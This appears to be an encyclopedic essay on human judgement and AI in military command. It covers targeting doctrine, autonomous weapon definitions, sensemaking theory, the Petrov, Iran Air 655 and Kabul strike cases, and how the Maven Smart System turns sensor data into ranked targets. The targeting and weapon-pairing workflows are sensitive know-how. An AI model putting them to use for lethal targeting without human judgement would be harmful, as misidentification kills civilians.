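# Human judgement and autonomous systems in high-stakes military decisions

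## Command decisions, decision support and autonomous weapons

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, and some weapons can pick out and attack a target after a person has switched them on. Both uses change the work of military command, which involves making quick decisions with lives at stake and information that is incomplete and sometimes false. Officers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners disagree about how much of that work machines can do and how much a person still does once machines share it.

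### Levels of decision

A command decision is a choice that commits other people to act or to hold back. Military writers sort these decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, a crew or unit decides how to fight the engagement in front of it. At the operational level, a headquarters decides which engagements to seek over weeks or months, and in what order, so that they add up to a campaign. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders decide what the war is for, what to risk for it, and when to stop.

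A decision made at one level often has effects at others. When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The effects can even reach national governments. Suppose a warship is escorting merchant vessels through a strait when its radar shows an aircraft closing on it, and the pilot does not answer the radio. The aircraft could be an attacker, a neutral state's patrol plane or an airliner with a broken radio. The officer on watch has perhaps a few minutes to make a tactical choice, but if the ship fires on the wrong aircraft, its government may find itself in a second war.

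That officer has the commander's intent and the rules of engagement as guidance. The commander's intent states the purpose and desired result of the operation, so that subordinates know what to aim for when the plan no longer fits. In this case, it might be to keep the strait open without drawing the coastal state into the fighting. Rules of engagement are orders about when, against whom and with how much force the crew may act. They might permit fire only at an aircraft that attacks or is clearly about to. Within those limits, the officer compares courses of action, which are possible plans for reaching the objective. The officer could call again on another frequency, turn the ship away, send a helicopter to look, or fire. Each option carries some risk of escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of the conflict that can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if the crew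 locks a fire-control radar onto the aircraft as a precaution, the pilot may take it as the start of an attack. The rules may also permit a shot that would go against the commander's intent, and more radar data cannot resolve that conflict.

### The targeting cycle

Most attacks begin with weeks of staff work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of US targeting doctrine, divides that work into six phases.

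Targeting starts with the commander, who states what the force should achieve, ranks the priorities and decides which approvals subordinates may give themselves. In target development, analysts study the adversary's systems, such as a fuel supply network, break them down into components, and work out what would have to happen to each one to produce the effect the commander wants. Planners then match weapons to targets by comparing the capabilities they have with the parts of the target that matter most. The commander approves the plan, and subordinate headquarters assign forces. Units plan the mission in detail and carry out the strike. Finally, staff assess whether the attack achieved its purpose and use their findings to plan the next round. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement throughout.

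The process is less orderly in practice than on paper, and the Joint Chiefs allow for its phases to overlap. They also distinguish deliberate targeting, which schedules attacks on known targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that emerge during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Dynamic targeting follows a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target and engage. Some targets require special caution because striking them could have political or diplomatic repercussions, so the procedure involves strategic as well as technical considerations. A separate Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on coordinating fires describes targeting as a combination of top-down guidance from the commander and bottom-up development of targets.

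Software can be used at any of these steps. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg News reporters reviewed the text, and NDTV carried their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes future AI that would close gaps in intelligence, check data from several platforms against one another and shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it. It also describes a shift from current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to systems in which AI initiates them while a person monitors.

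### The same software in three arrangements

A decision-support system gives people information, rankings, predictions or recommendations but does not carry out the action itself. The US military's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, is an example. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. By this definition, a drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. The definition also does not require a weapon to contain any AI.

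A second set of terms describes the person's position. Someone in the loop must approve each action, someone on the loop can watch the system and stop it, and someone out of the loop has no part in its actions after activation.

In the warship example, the software might estimate what each radar contact probably is from its speed, height and heading, then rank the contacts by threat. The same classification code can be used with three levels of human control. If the software marks a contact in red and recommends a missile, but the ship fires nothing until the officer presses a key, the officer is in the loop and the software is decision support. If the ranking is connected directly to the weapon, which fires when a contact crosses a set range unless the officer stops it, the officer is on the loop. If the captain switches the whole system to automatic, and nobody takes part between detection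 and firing, the crew are out of the loop.

Real weapons move between these arrangements. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a human can track. The Altius drones made by the American firm Anduril can complete an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the firm's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes this case and reasonably concludes that autonomy depends both on the engineering and on whether a military chooses to let the weapon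 act.

Whether an officer must approve every shot does not determine how much judgement the officer exercises. One officer on the ship might have to approve each shot, see a red symbol for a contact with eight seconds left to act, and press the key. Another might spend an hour studying charts of the civil air routes before turning on the automatic mode, then let it fire for only the next twenty minutes, and only at contacts that are low, fast and inside a narrow sector. He has almost certainly exercised more control than she has, even though she is in the loop and he is out of it.

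Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop terms such as "human in the loop" for these weapons. In his view they suggest continuous supervision that even conventional weapons lack, since many missiles cannot be recalled after launch. He also argues that their meaning depends on the level of decision being described. Somebody has always authorised the mission, so at the operational level there is always a human in the loop, whatever happens at the moment of firing. He prefers to speak of an informed human decision before the use of force.

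He is right about the confusion, but his replacement is also loose. Just Security points out that the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and in 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right level varies with circumstances. Judgement given in advance can also become outdated. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier by reconnaissance. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander selected those targets. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cites a 2015 Human Rights Watch report that counted people as effectively out of the loop where their supervision was too limited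 to matter.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems face extra review and which ones a treaty might one day ban. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Gubrud (2015) found that wording helpful because it avoided arguments about free will, but objected to the directive's treatment of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. These weapons were exempt from the directive's certification requirement even when their purpose was to kill people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* lists other weapons outside the autonomous class, including "fire-and-forget" bombs and munitions that circle until the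 right moment to hit a target a person has designated.

In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* objects that this comes close to requiring general intelligence. A machine would have to grasp something like commander's intent to qualify, so a government could field weapons that choose their own targets and still truthfully deny having autonomous weapons.

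In September 2026 government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to characterise lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the convention's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate for a binding treaty. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts that the experts' agreement is very deep. "Operating together" is looser than the wording of earlier drafts, which required components to be "functionally integrated" and so excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile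 battery able to fire without it. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second confirm it and any of several weapons attack it, and the combination can change from one strike to the next. Sari argues that because the text refers to what a combination is *capable* of, a sensor or an analytical program could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might supply data to one.

That would be a real change, because SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that an earlier draft did not cover AI decision support for targeting, of the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The CSIS researchers Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Pentagon to go further and deliberately count as an autonomous weapon any software that can select and engage targets through the munitions it commands. They have a point, because in a networked force the software that selects a target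 may be far from the munition that strikes it. But their definition still covers only systems that act without "further intervention" by a person, so software whose every recommendation a person approves within seconds would still be decision support, even if the person added very little.

The facts about how a weapon was used can be as hard to establish as a definition of autonomy. A 2021 UN report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, being used without a data link to an operator against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

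### Three positions

The main positions in the debate differ on what machines can judge, what people add, and whether oversight preserves that contribution.

Advocates of delegation first cite the need for speed and the loss of radio links. Horowitz expects US forces to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and jamming in Ukraine already disrupts drones that depend on a distant pilot. Bondar and Mande add that people are in short supply, since drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of that war and a single first-person-view drone can occupy three to six people. The unpublished US doctrine states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But Horowitz finds it far easier to imagine reliable weapons against ships and aircraft than a machine that judges whether an individual is a combatant. The evidence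 is also weaker than the argument for delegation. Bondar and Mande write both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Defenders of human command argue that people should make some decisions even if doing so is slower. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), warn of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and an erosion of accountability. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon has used in operations against Iran, fell out with the Pentagon over the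 company's claims that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better engineering could resolve the concern about reliability, but not Guterres's moral objection.

The Pentagon's public position is that people and software should divide the work. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, promises a network of AI agents that gives commanders better information faster "while keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Several targeting experts hope that more automation would catch human mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. The arrangement is attractive because, on the warship, it would free the officer to think about the coastal state while software monitors the sky. It depends on the officer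 still having the time, information and inclination to disagree with the software.

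## How commanders make sense of a situation

The officer on the warship needs an independent view of the approaching aircraft to disagree with the software. Psychologists call forming such a view sensemaking, which involves working out what is happening and what it means, both before and while choosing what to do. In bottom-up sensemaking, a person builds an explanation from data, such as the aircraft's speed, height and radio silence. In top-down sensemaking, a person interprets the data through an explanation, purpose or expectation they already have. For example, an officer who has spent the morning reading warnings of an air attack may see a threat in a radar track that a colleague with an airline timetable takes for a delayed passenger flight.

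### Loops, frames and recognition

The best-known model of sensemaking comes from a 2005 study of intelligence analysts by Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (Berret and Munzner, 2022) reviews its stages. Suppose an analyst wants to know why fishing boats have started leaving a harbour at night. She gathers port photographs, radio intercepts and fuel records, and puts anything that might matter into what Pirolli and Card call a shoebox. She then extracts a smaller evidence file from the shoebox, which might contain three boats that sat low in the water and two calls to the same number. She arranges the evidence into a schema, perhaps a timeline, and notices that the boats leave after lorries arrive. She forms the hypothesis that a militia is moving rockets by sea, and presents it to her commander.

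When the commander asks whether the cargo could be smuggled diesel, the analyst has to work from theory back to data. Smugglers would head for a port where diesel sells for more, so she checks the timeline for destinations, then goes back to the shoebox for photographs she had thought irrelevant, and may request new ones. *Quoka Atlas of Scholarly Knowledge Production* (2021) describes the model as two loops, one for foraging, in which people find information and organise it into evidence, and one for sensemaking, in which they build a story and test hypotheses. Analysts move up and down through both. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (2018) reports the criticism that real analysts think much less linearly than this. The model also suits people who have hours or days, unlike the officer on the warship.

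In 2006, the psychologist Gary Klein, who has studied people under time pressure, introduced the *Data-Frame Theory* with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. A frame is the explanation a person uses to select and interpret data, and the person also adjusts the frame to fit the data. People form a frame from two or three cues, then use it to decide what to look for next and what to ignore. An officer whose frame is "airliner", for example, expects the aircraft to climb steadily, follow a civil air route and send a civilian code from its transponder, the device that answers radar signals with an identifying number.

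Then the aircraft turns towards the ship. The officer can elaborate the frame by adding a detail, such as a storm the pilot is avoiding, defend it by deciding that the radar has briefly confused two tracks, or replace it with another, such as "attacker". Any of these can be right. Radars do confuse tracks, and an officer who changed frames at every odd reading would never settle on one. The theory describes how people respond to surprising data, but not how to decide which surprises to take seriously.

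Experience seems to help mainly by giving people better frames. A contributor to the Commoncog forum discussion *How Experts Sensemake* reports that experts and novices construct, question, elaborate and replace frames in the same ways. If so, a veteran air-defence officer reasons much as a recruit does but can compare a radar track with many more kinds of flight.

Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how people get from a frame to an action. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and examined 156 of their decisions. In roughly four out of five, the commanders recognised the fire as a type they knew and did not compare options, as the researchers had expected them to. Once they recognised the type, they knew which cues to watch, what should happen next, a sensible goal and a usual response. A commander then imagined carrying out that response and gave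 the order if it seemed workable. Otherwise, the commander adjusted it or considered another, stopping at the first that would do.

Deciding by recognition is fast, and it explains how officers can act well without listing courses of action, but it depends on recognising the situation correctly. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who is better known for cataloguing errors of intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment has regular patterns and people have been able to learn them through feedback. Fire commanders attend hundreds of fires, but almost no officer has seen a nuclear attack begin or shot at an aircraft that might be an airliner.

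### Deduction, induction and abduction

The dispute over whether machines can make sense of a situation has centred on three types of inference. Deduction applies a general rule to a case. If every airliner on a route transmits a civilian code, and this aircraft is an airliner on that route, then it transmits one. The conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from cases. After watching two hundred aircraft fly the route without attacking anyone, an officer infers that aircraft on it are generally harmless. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) gives the example of staff planners, who deduce an enemy's moves from its doctrine and induce them from its recent operations.

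Abduction is inferring a plausible explanation from an observation. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who named it, reasoned roughly that if a hypothesis would make a surprising fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Creative leaps in theory* gives the example of a shopper who supposes from a stranger's clothes that he works in the shop, though he may simply like the shirt. The conclusion can be wrong, and people can do well or badly both at thinking of possible explanations and at choosing among them. Abduction is also routine in military work. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, calls it the type of inference that intelligence officers use most.

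Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that this rules out AI command. They say that decisions in war require abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, and that neither can replace the other, so more data or computing power would not help. They apply this argument to tactics as well as strategy, which makes them stricter than many other sceptics. They criticise two earlier writers who denied that success at the board game Go amounts to strategy, but who still credited AI with some tactical ability without examining the logic behind it.

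Hunter and Bowen's argument is strongest when an enemy is trying to do something unusual. A system that has learned from two hundred harmless flights is a poor guide to a pilot who chose the civil route because those flights were harmless. Their argument from undecidability, which they describe as the biggest hurdle, is weaker. A problem is undecidable when no procedure can solve every instance of it. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering contains such problems, and war may well contain them too. But human commanders cannot solve every instance either, and nobody expects them to, so undecidability alone does not show that commanders have an advantage over machines.

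### Boyd's loop and Johnson's argument

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and theorist. Boyd described decision-making in combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that Boyd considered orientation central, and that armed forces often misread the loop as a lesson about speed, in which the faster side can act before its opponent has understood the last move. In Boyd's fuller version, orientation is a form of top-down sensemaking with feedback. People use their culture, experience and earlier knowledge to interpret new information. Their orientation also affects what they look for, decide and do, and the results then change their orientation.

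Johnson argues against automating the loop because machine learning is poorly suited to war. It finds patterns in past data, and it works best when the data are good and the task is stable, as in logistics or sorting satellite images. War is unstable because the enemy reacts, and small events can have very large effects. Data also tend to be scarcest for the highest-stakes decisions. There are no records of nuclear exchanges to train on, so a system for nuclear crises would have to learn from simulations, which contain their designers' assumptions about how an adversary behaves. People facing something new can reason abductively and question their own thinking. Johnson also argues that restricting AI to tactical tasks will not contain its consequences, because tactical decisions can have strategic effects. He concludes that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important at every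 level. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who distinguish machine prediction from human judgement, reach much the same conclusion.

Boyd's loop is a weak basis for claims about what machines can never do. Johnson reports that critics find it too abstract and hard to test, and he defends it as a helpful analogy. He also once describes induction as "inference from general rules", which is closer to deduction. His practical point about orientation is better. If software picks which contacts the officer sees and in what order, it has already done part of the orienting, and a tired officer may accept the result without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

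*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* builds on Johnson but is more hopeful. It accepts that models trained on historical data can narrow a commander's reading of a situation, but expects them to help at each step of the loop by filtering sensor data, highlighting correlations and testing more scenarios than a staff could. It also states that worries about machines do not show that people decide better, since people make mistakes and break laws too. Johnson admits that human intuition produces biases and blind spots. He claims only that experience, emotion and luck give people "a sporting chance" of clear judgement in war, and that chance could be measured.

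### Language models and the production of hypotheses

Hunter and Bowen submitted their paper on 3 November 2022, less than a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models are built with machine learning, and they do generate explanations. A current model given the example of the silent aircraft in the strait will readily suggest that it could be an airliner with a broken radio, a patrol plane, a defector, an attacker or a drone, and will list evidence that would distinguish these possibilities. Researchers now routinely test models on abductive tasks, such as writing an explanation for an everyday event or picking the more likely of two causes.

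Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build an engine that would generate "explicit alternative interpretations" of events from conflicting and possibly deceptive sources. A start-up working with DARPA said at the time that no abductive reasoning framework could operate at scale.

The claim that machine learning cannot produce abductive inferences therefore looks wrong, at least for the first of abduction's two tasks. The argument is weak where it infers what a system can do from how it learned. A model that learned by finding statistical regularities in text can still propose an explanation for a new case. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the model only reproduces the form of explanations people have already written, but a commander who recognises a fire or an ambush also draws on earlier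 cases.

Choosing among explanations is harder, and much of the sceptics' argument still holds there. An officer with three minutes to decide can do little with a list of five possibilities unless they are ranked correctly, and the correct ranking may depend on facts about the strait that morning that nobody has given the model. Military Strategy Magazine reports that in US Army War College experiments with theatre-level staff officers, language models lacked dependable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and reliable long-term memory. These are serious defects in a planning aid, but they are defects of particular models at a particular time, and engineers can attach a calculator, a mapping program or a database. Hunter and Bowen made the stronger claim that no such improvement could ever be enough.

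A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that an advanced system may give a plausible explanation that bears little resemblance to how it reached its answer. An officer who checks only the explanation could then approve a bad recommendation. People also give sincere but false accounts of why they believed something, and investigators have documented some cases that ended in deaths.

### Petrov's false alarm

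Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer signalled that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. A missile from the American Midwest would take about half an hour to arrive, and Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Within about five minutes he reported a false alarm.

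The political context did not favour that reading. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. But Petrov's training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, to destroy Soviet missiles before they could launch. Five missiles would start a nuclear war and leave almost the entire Soviet arsenal intact to retaliate. He also knew that his superiors had rushed the satellite system into service and that it had faults. The specialists who watched the satellites' images told him they could see no missile. Ground radars had detected nothing either, although any missiles would still have been below their horizon.

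His reasoning was abductive. He judged that a fault in the new system explained the five reported launches better than a surprise attack, which would be unlikely to begin with so few missiles. The software classified flashes of light as rocket engines one at a time and did not assess whether five rockets made sense as the start of a war. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds at a certain angle as launches.

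In interviews years later, which are the source for much of this account, Petrov said he had put the odds of a false alarm at about even when he made the call. His frame could also have misled him, since strategists on both sides had considered a small first strike aimed at the enemy's leaders. He kept a false report from reaching anxious leaders as a true one, but it is unclear whether he alone prevented a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems.

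Software could have used some of what he knew. Engineers could have fed the radar and image data into the same program and lowered its confidence to reflect its record of faults. They could also have added the rule that real attacks are large, though nobody had written it down. Automating that rule would be dangerous, because an enemy who discovered it could keep a first strike small enough to be dismissed as a false alarm.

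### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

The crew of USS Vincennes had a theory about the aircraft they were tracking, and data from their own equipment contradicted it. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 Iranian time, an Airbus A300 took off 27 minutes late for a short flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. At 10:24, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

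Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed the Airbus climbing steadily inside a civil air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But early in the flight one operator reported a second code, which the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators found no sign that the Airbus had sent it. They thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

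After word spread through the control room of the Vincennes that an approaching aircraft was an F-14, crew members began to report that it was descending and speeding up towards them. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. A sailor had checked the airline schedules but hadn't found the flight, which was running late, and the ship's clocks were set to a different time zone from the airport's. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but many were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the lack of reply seemed to confirm the threat. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

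Fogarty's report attributed much of the error to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit a scenario already in mind. In Klein's terms, the crew defended their frame, which they had reasons to hold. Intelligence had warned them about F-14s at Bandar Abbas, they were in a gun battle, and fourteen months earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judged that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he believed, and placed much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle.

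The equipment made the mistake easier to make. Aegis showed altitude as a small number on a separate display, so an operator had to remember successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts point out that the system changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to another aircraft, which was descending. An operator who typed in the old number would have read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. That could explain part of the false report even if nobody's memory was distorted. But the correct figures were on the ship throughout, and nobody with the authority to stop the attack put them together. The commander of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat.

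### The Kabul drone strike

The Vincennes crew had only a few minutes, under fire, but the American strike cell that watched a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans outside the airport, and there were intelligence reports that another attack was close and might involve a white Corolla. The strike cell saw the driver visit a building they associated with Islamic State and load what they took for explosives. Just before 5 p.m., a drone fired a missile at the car in a family courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

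The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He had spent the day running errands and giving colleagues lifts, and the containers he loaded held water. The military at first said that the strike had stopped an imminent attack and that a second explosion showed there had been bombs in the car. It acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, after reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements. Investigators later thought a gas tank was more likely to have caused the second explosion.

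Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that November that it had not violated the law of war. He blamed errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the team's interpretation, and that units share more of what they know and review how they check for civilians before a strike.

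In probability theory, evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Suppose a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to drive a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and to load heavy containers and stop at several addresses. Eight hours of such observations would then not change the odds that the driver was a bomber. The team had the time that the Vincennes crew lacked, but seems to have spent it collecting details that fitted both explanations and counting them as evidence for one.

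### Comparing machines with actual commanders

In all three cases, people interpreted the data through a prior frame. Petrov rejected a warning that was rated highly reliable because it didn't match how he expected a nuclear war to start, while a crew that expected an F-14 rejected accurate readings. In Kabul, a frame made ordinary errands look like preparations for an attack. Prior frames add context that the data lack, but they also make people misread the data. It would be hard to keep the benefit without the harm, since a person with no expectations about war would have had no reason to doubt the satellites.

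Hunter and Bowen may be right that war requires abductive reasoning, but the Vincennes crew were reasoning abductively when they settled on a false explanation. This weakens any argument that compares a real machine with an ideal commander. Comparing a perfected machine with a panicking crew is no better. The right comparison is with how officers actually perform with the same information and time as the software, and it must include failures to act as well as wrongful attacks. The Navy's inquiry into the Stark faulted her officers for not defending the ship. A system that never fired on an ambiguous aircraft would have spared Iran Air 655, but it would also have failed to defend the Stark.

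Comparing human judgement with automated systems is difficult because the well-known cases are a poor sample. Petrov became famous because he was right, and nobody has published a count of the officers who dismissed warnings, rightly or wrongly. The cases suggest that whether a person or a program does better depends on whether the error is in the data or in people's reading of it. A simple program that announced "climbing, civilian code" every ten seconds would have done better than the crew of the Vincennes, but one that announced the satellite data in Petrov's bunker would have repeated a false alarm.

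## How machines turn data into targets and plans

Modern targeting software combines readings like those that were spread across several displays on the Vincennes. The Pentagon's best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to bring AI to US forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered that the system become a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget.

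### From sensor to screen

A lorry parked under trees beside a warehouse in a war zone could be carrying rockets or vegetables. A system like Maven processes data about the lorry in several steps, and each step keeps some facts and drops others.

The system first needs data, and by 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to Maven. Sources for this kind of work include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. People could not look at it all. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. Each record has a place and a time. But events are not recorded where nobody had pointed a sensor, and an enemy who knows which roads the drones watch can send rockets down another one.

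Fusion puts the records on the same map and timeline and works out which of them refer to the same object. A video of the lorry, a radar return and a phone signal from the same spot become a single entry. This saves analysts a lot of work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. But the merged entry can hide where its parts came from, so three reports look independent even if two of them came from the same informant. And if the software merges the wrong records, it can attribute a passer-by's phone to the driver, and every later step will be based on that mistake.

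Next, an object detector labels what is in the images. The detector is a neural network that engineers train on pictures in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around vehicles and buildings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, puts the training material for a single algorithm at perhaps 10,000 labelled images. In a new picture, the network scores each possible box and label, and the software displays those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real targets but raises more false alarms. The detector represents shape, size and texture, and it can use only the labels its designers chose. The strike cell in Kabul would have learned nothing new from a perfect detector, which would have marked Zemari Ahmadi's Corolla as a white car and his containers as containers.

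Stored records can supply some of the missing meaning. Armed forces keep files on known military sites and earlier sightings, and lists of hospitals, schools and other places they must not strike. If the files list the warehouse as an army depot, the lorry looks more suspicious. But the files can be out of date. Military Times reported that preliminary findings on the American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 pointed to outdated intelligence.

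The software then ranks the candidates. A simple ranking adds up scores for a target's importance, the confidence of the identification and how soon the target might move, weighted to represent the commander's priorities. This method scores each target separately, so it can miss how a strike would affect later operations. A bridge may deserve first place today because enemy supplies cross it, but the commander's own brigade may need it next week. The ranking also affects which targets people consider, since they may never look at the one in four-hundredth place.

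Pairing a target with a weapon suits software better. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, and Maven proposes nearby aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Most of those numbers come from physics and decent records. The comparison doesn't account for troops who may need the same aircraft an hour later, unless someone has entered that need. It also leaves out how a neighbouring government will react to jets near its border.

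All of this ends up on a shared map, where the user can correct the labels, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand. The map shows where things are more clearly than it shows how uncertain the information is. A valley that looks empty on the screen may be empty, or no sensor may have covered it, or the vehicles in it may be well camouflaged. Maven also restricts what each user sees according to role and security clearance, so two officers looking at the same lorry may see different evidence without realising it.

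Automation greatly reduces the labour needed for targeting. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. However, the comparison is between an exercise with practice targets and a real war, and it covers efficiency but not how many targets either cell got wrong. Army leaders now want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack a target. If 20 people divided these decisions equally, with only one person working on each, they would each have 72 seconds per decision.

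### Published accuracy figures

The public numbers on accuracy are few and old. In December 2017 Project Maven sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to label video from small ScanEagle drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80 per cent of the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In 2021 an Air Force general described a different, experimental targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. He blamed the training data. The most quoted Maven figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

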